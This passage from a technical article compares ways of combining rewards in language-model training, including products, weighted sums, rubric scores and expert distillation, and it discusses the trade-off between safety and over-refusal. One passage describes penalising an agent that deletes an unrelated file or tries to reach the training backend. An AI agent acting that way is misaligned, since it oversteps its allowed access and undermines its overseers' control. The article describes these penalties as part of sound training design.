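| Helpfulness model only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Reward model with human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Rules with fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules with hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules with hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The row for human safety data is from a second attempt, after the team corrected the labels. All three sets of rule weights balanced safety and over-refusal about equally well, with combined scores of 94.1, 93.1 and 92.9 and standard errors of just under one point. The weights mostly determined where the model ended up on the trade-off, and larger ones made it safer but more prone to refuse. They also had a large effect on the style of refusals, which wouldn't have been visible from the two main objectives alone.

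Changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer also shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal, so the prompt mix acts as a second, less visible set of weights.

### From sums to products

For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward for safety-related prompts of

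$$r = h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s=0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a fairly high $h$ if it explains itself and suggests a constructive alternative. The table compares the product with two weighted sums for four invented responses to a risky question, with the helpfulness weight first.

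| Response | h | s | Product | Sum, w = (0.5, 0.5) | Sum, w = (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.70 | **0.82** |
| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | **0.60** | **0.80** | 0.68 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The equal-weight sum also scores the safe overview highest, but it gives the dangerous instructions almost the same score as a curt refusal. With more weight on helpfulness, the dangerous instructions score higher than the safe overview. Like the minimum discussed earlier, the product needs scores with a meaningful zero.

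In a controlled experiment, the new training made answers safer than refusal training did when a request could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. It also made safe answers more helpful. However, the two versions differed in both their supervised examples and their reward, and neither used a weighted sum. The results therefore support the approach as a whole but don't show that multiplying rewards works better than adding them.

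Length penalties have changed in the same way. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length, instead of using the usual subtraction, $R-\lambda\ell$ for a response of length $\ell$. A wrong answer with zero reward then gains nothing by being short, which removes the incentive for the nine-token answers described earlier.

An agent's reward can also be a sum that certain violations override. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward for using tools is the share $c$ of required criteria that the agent meets, minus a penalty for prohibited content. If the agent causes an unrequested side effect, the reward becomes $0.25c-0.25$ instead. An agent that completes the whole task but also deletes an unrelated file therefore gets zero, the same as an agent that does nothing. An agent that tries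 to reach the training environment's backend gets −0.25 regardless of $c$.

### Rubrics use weighted sums, but the exact weights matter little

Weighted sums remain common in rubric rewards. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, and a language model acts as the judge that decides which items a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine $k$ items as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j},$$

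where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets item $j$ and 0 otherwise. This is linear scalarisation with different objectives for every prompt. The team set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One of their rubrics concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. It has two essential items (the right formula and a safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that gets everything right except the dose scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81, while a terse answer with only the right formula and dose scores 2/5.3 = 0.38. The first answer scores higher despite failing an essential item, because enough lesser items can outweigh an essential one in a weighted sum.

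Gunjal and colleagues also let the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating, which worked better overall than the fixed sum. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but hard to tune and sometimes brittle. In a further test on medical questions, the choice of criteria mattered more than their stated importance. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%.

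Two 2026 papers on safety point the same way. *RUBAS* (2026) compared one fixed set of weights with weights that the judge wrote for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness changed by at most a point in either direction, so the team kept the fixed weights because they are simpler and easier to reproduce. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the sum

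$$R_o = R_{sr}+\alpha_1R_{nm}+\alpha_2R_c+\alpha_3R_u,$$

where the last three terms reward non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. Equal values of $\alpha$ did best on two safety benchmarks, while ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training unstable. Because both benchmarks measure safety, they can't show whether a larger weight on usefulness made the answers more useful.

Moderate changes in the weights probably matter little here because many rubric items don't conflict. For example, an answer can state the right dose and also explain the calculation. For objectives that do conflict, such as safety and willingness to answer, the hand-set weights in OpenAI's experiments noticeably affected the results.

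Some developers use different weights for each question. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, assigns a weight to each item in a question's rubric, and a judge scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1. The developer still sets these weights, and the user can't change them.

### What reports on open models disclose

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes part of Nvidia's reward formula. In the RLHF stage, the reward is a base quality score plus two length terms, one for the model's reasoning and one for its answer, each with a weight of 0.5. Good responses can also earn a bonus for being concise. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this scheme for another model, so a weight chosen for one project can become the default for the next.

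*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives less detail about its trade-offs. Nvidia steers the model's safety behaviour with written principles, which a generative reward model (a language model that reasons before it scores) applies to the responses. For a low-effort mode with shorter reasoning, the report describes the reward only as a function of correctness and the number of tokens. Low-effort prompts made up 2% of the reinforcement learning prompts at first and 1% later. The main stage of training covered 21 environments at once, including mathematics, chat and safety, because training on one environment at a time made the model much worse at other tasks.

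DeepSeek has moved away from training on everything together. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that improved helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces mixed reinforcement learning with more than ten separately trained experts, which then teach a single student model. The student $\pi$ minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z, \qquad \pi^*=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i\pi_i^{w_i},$$

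where $\pi_i$ is expert $i$. The left-hand side is DeepSeek's objective, and the equality holds whenever the weights sum to one. The ideal student is therefore the weighted geometric mean from the section on combining experts, compressed into one model that runs at normal speed. If each expert were the ideal policy for a single reward, the student would be the ideal MORLHF policy. DeepSeek's experts mostly cover different subjects, however, and the student is supposed to follow the mathematics expert on mathematics and the coding expert on code. The report says that the weights usually reflect each expert's importance but gives no values. Nor does it explain how the rubric-based reward model weighs its criteria.

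DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Super each have three reasoning modes, which let users trade accuracy against length and cost. For its modes, DeepSeek trained separate experts with different length penalties, then taught all the modes to one student model. A few named settings were apparently enough for this trade-off, and choosing the wrong one wastes time or lowers accuracy but does not remove a safeguard.

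### A worked choice: two objectives and three groups

Suppose a developer has two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and three groups of users. The general public sends 85% of the requests, schools send 10% and security companies send 5%. The table uses the earlier responses A, B and C, whose rewards are (2, 0), (1.2, 1.2) and (0, 2), with $\beta=0.2$ and equal reference probabilities. Pairs list helpfulness first. Each score in the table is the average weighted reward under the group's own weights.

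| Group | Preferred weights | One equal-weight model | A model for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Schools | (0.3, 0.7) | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Security companies | (0.7, 0.3) | 1.12 | 1.34 |

Averaged over all requests, one fixed run scores almost as well as separate models, 1.12 compared with 1.15, but it does much worse in schools. The equal-weight model gives pupils response A, which is helpful but harmful, 21% of the time, while a model trained for schools gives it 1.3% of the time. Separate models reduce how often security companies get the unhelpful response C by the same amount.

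Three separate models are the best choice here. With LoRA, they can share one copy of the original model, and the service can choose which adapter to load based on the account type, so a pupil can't switch to the security setting. A single weight-conditioned model could match their scores, but in Lee and colleagues' setup it would save about 19 GPU hours, too little to justify checking that it follows the reward weights it is given. For a very large model, two fewer training runs could save more than a week on 1,000 GPUs, and the conditioned model would be worth testing.

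One run with fixed weights would be enough if the groups preferred nearly the same weights. If schools preferred (0.45, 0.55) and security companies preferred (0.55, 0.45), each group would gain less than 0.02 points from having its own model. Schools would still get response A 12% of the time from their own model, so they would need a filter with either model.

A weight-conditioned model is the practical option if the developer has twelve business customers who each want their own balance and revise it during the year. Separate models would require twelve training runs for every new base model and another run for each revision. The developer should let the customers' administrators set the weights, keep the harmlessness weight within a tested range, and remove any weights that users type into their messages.
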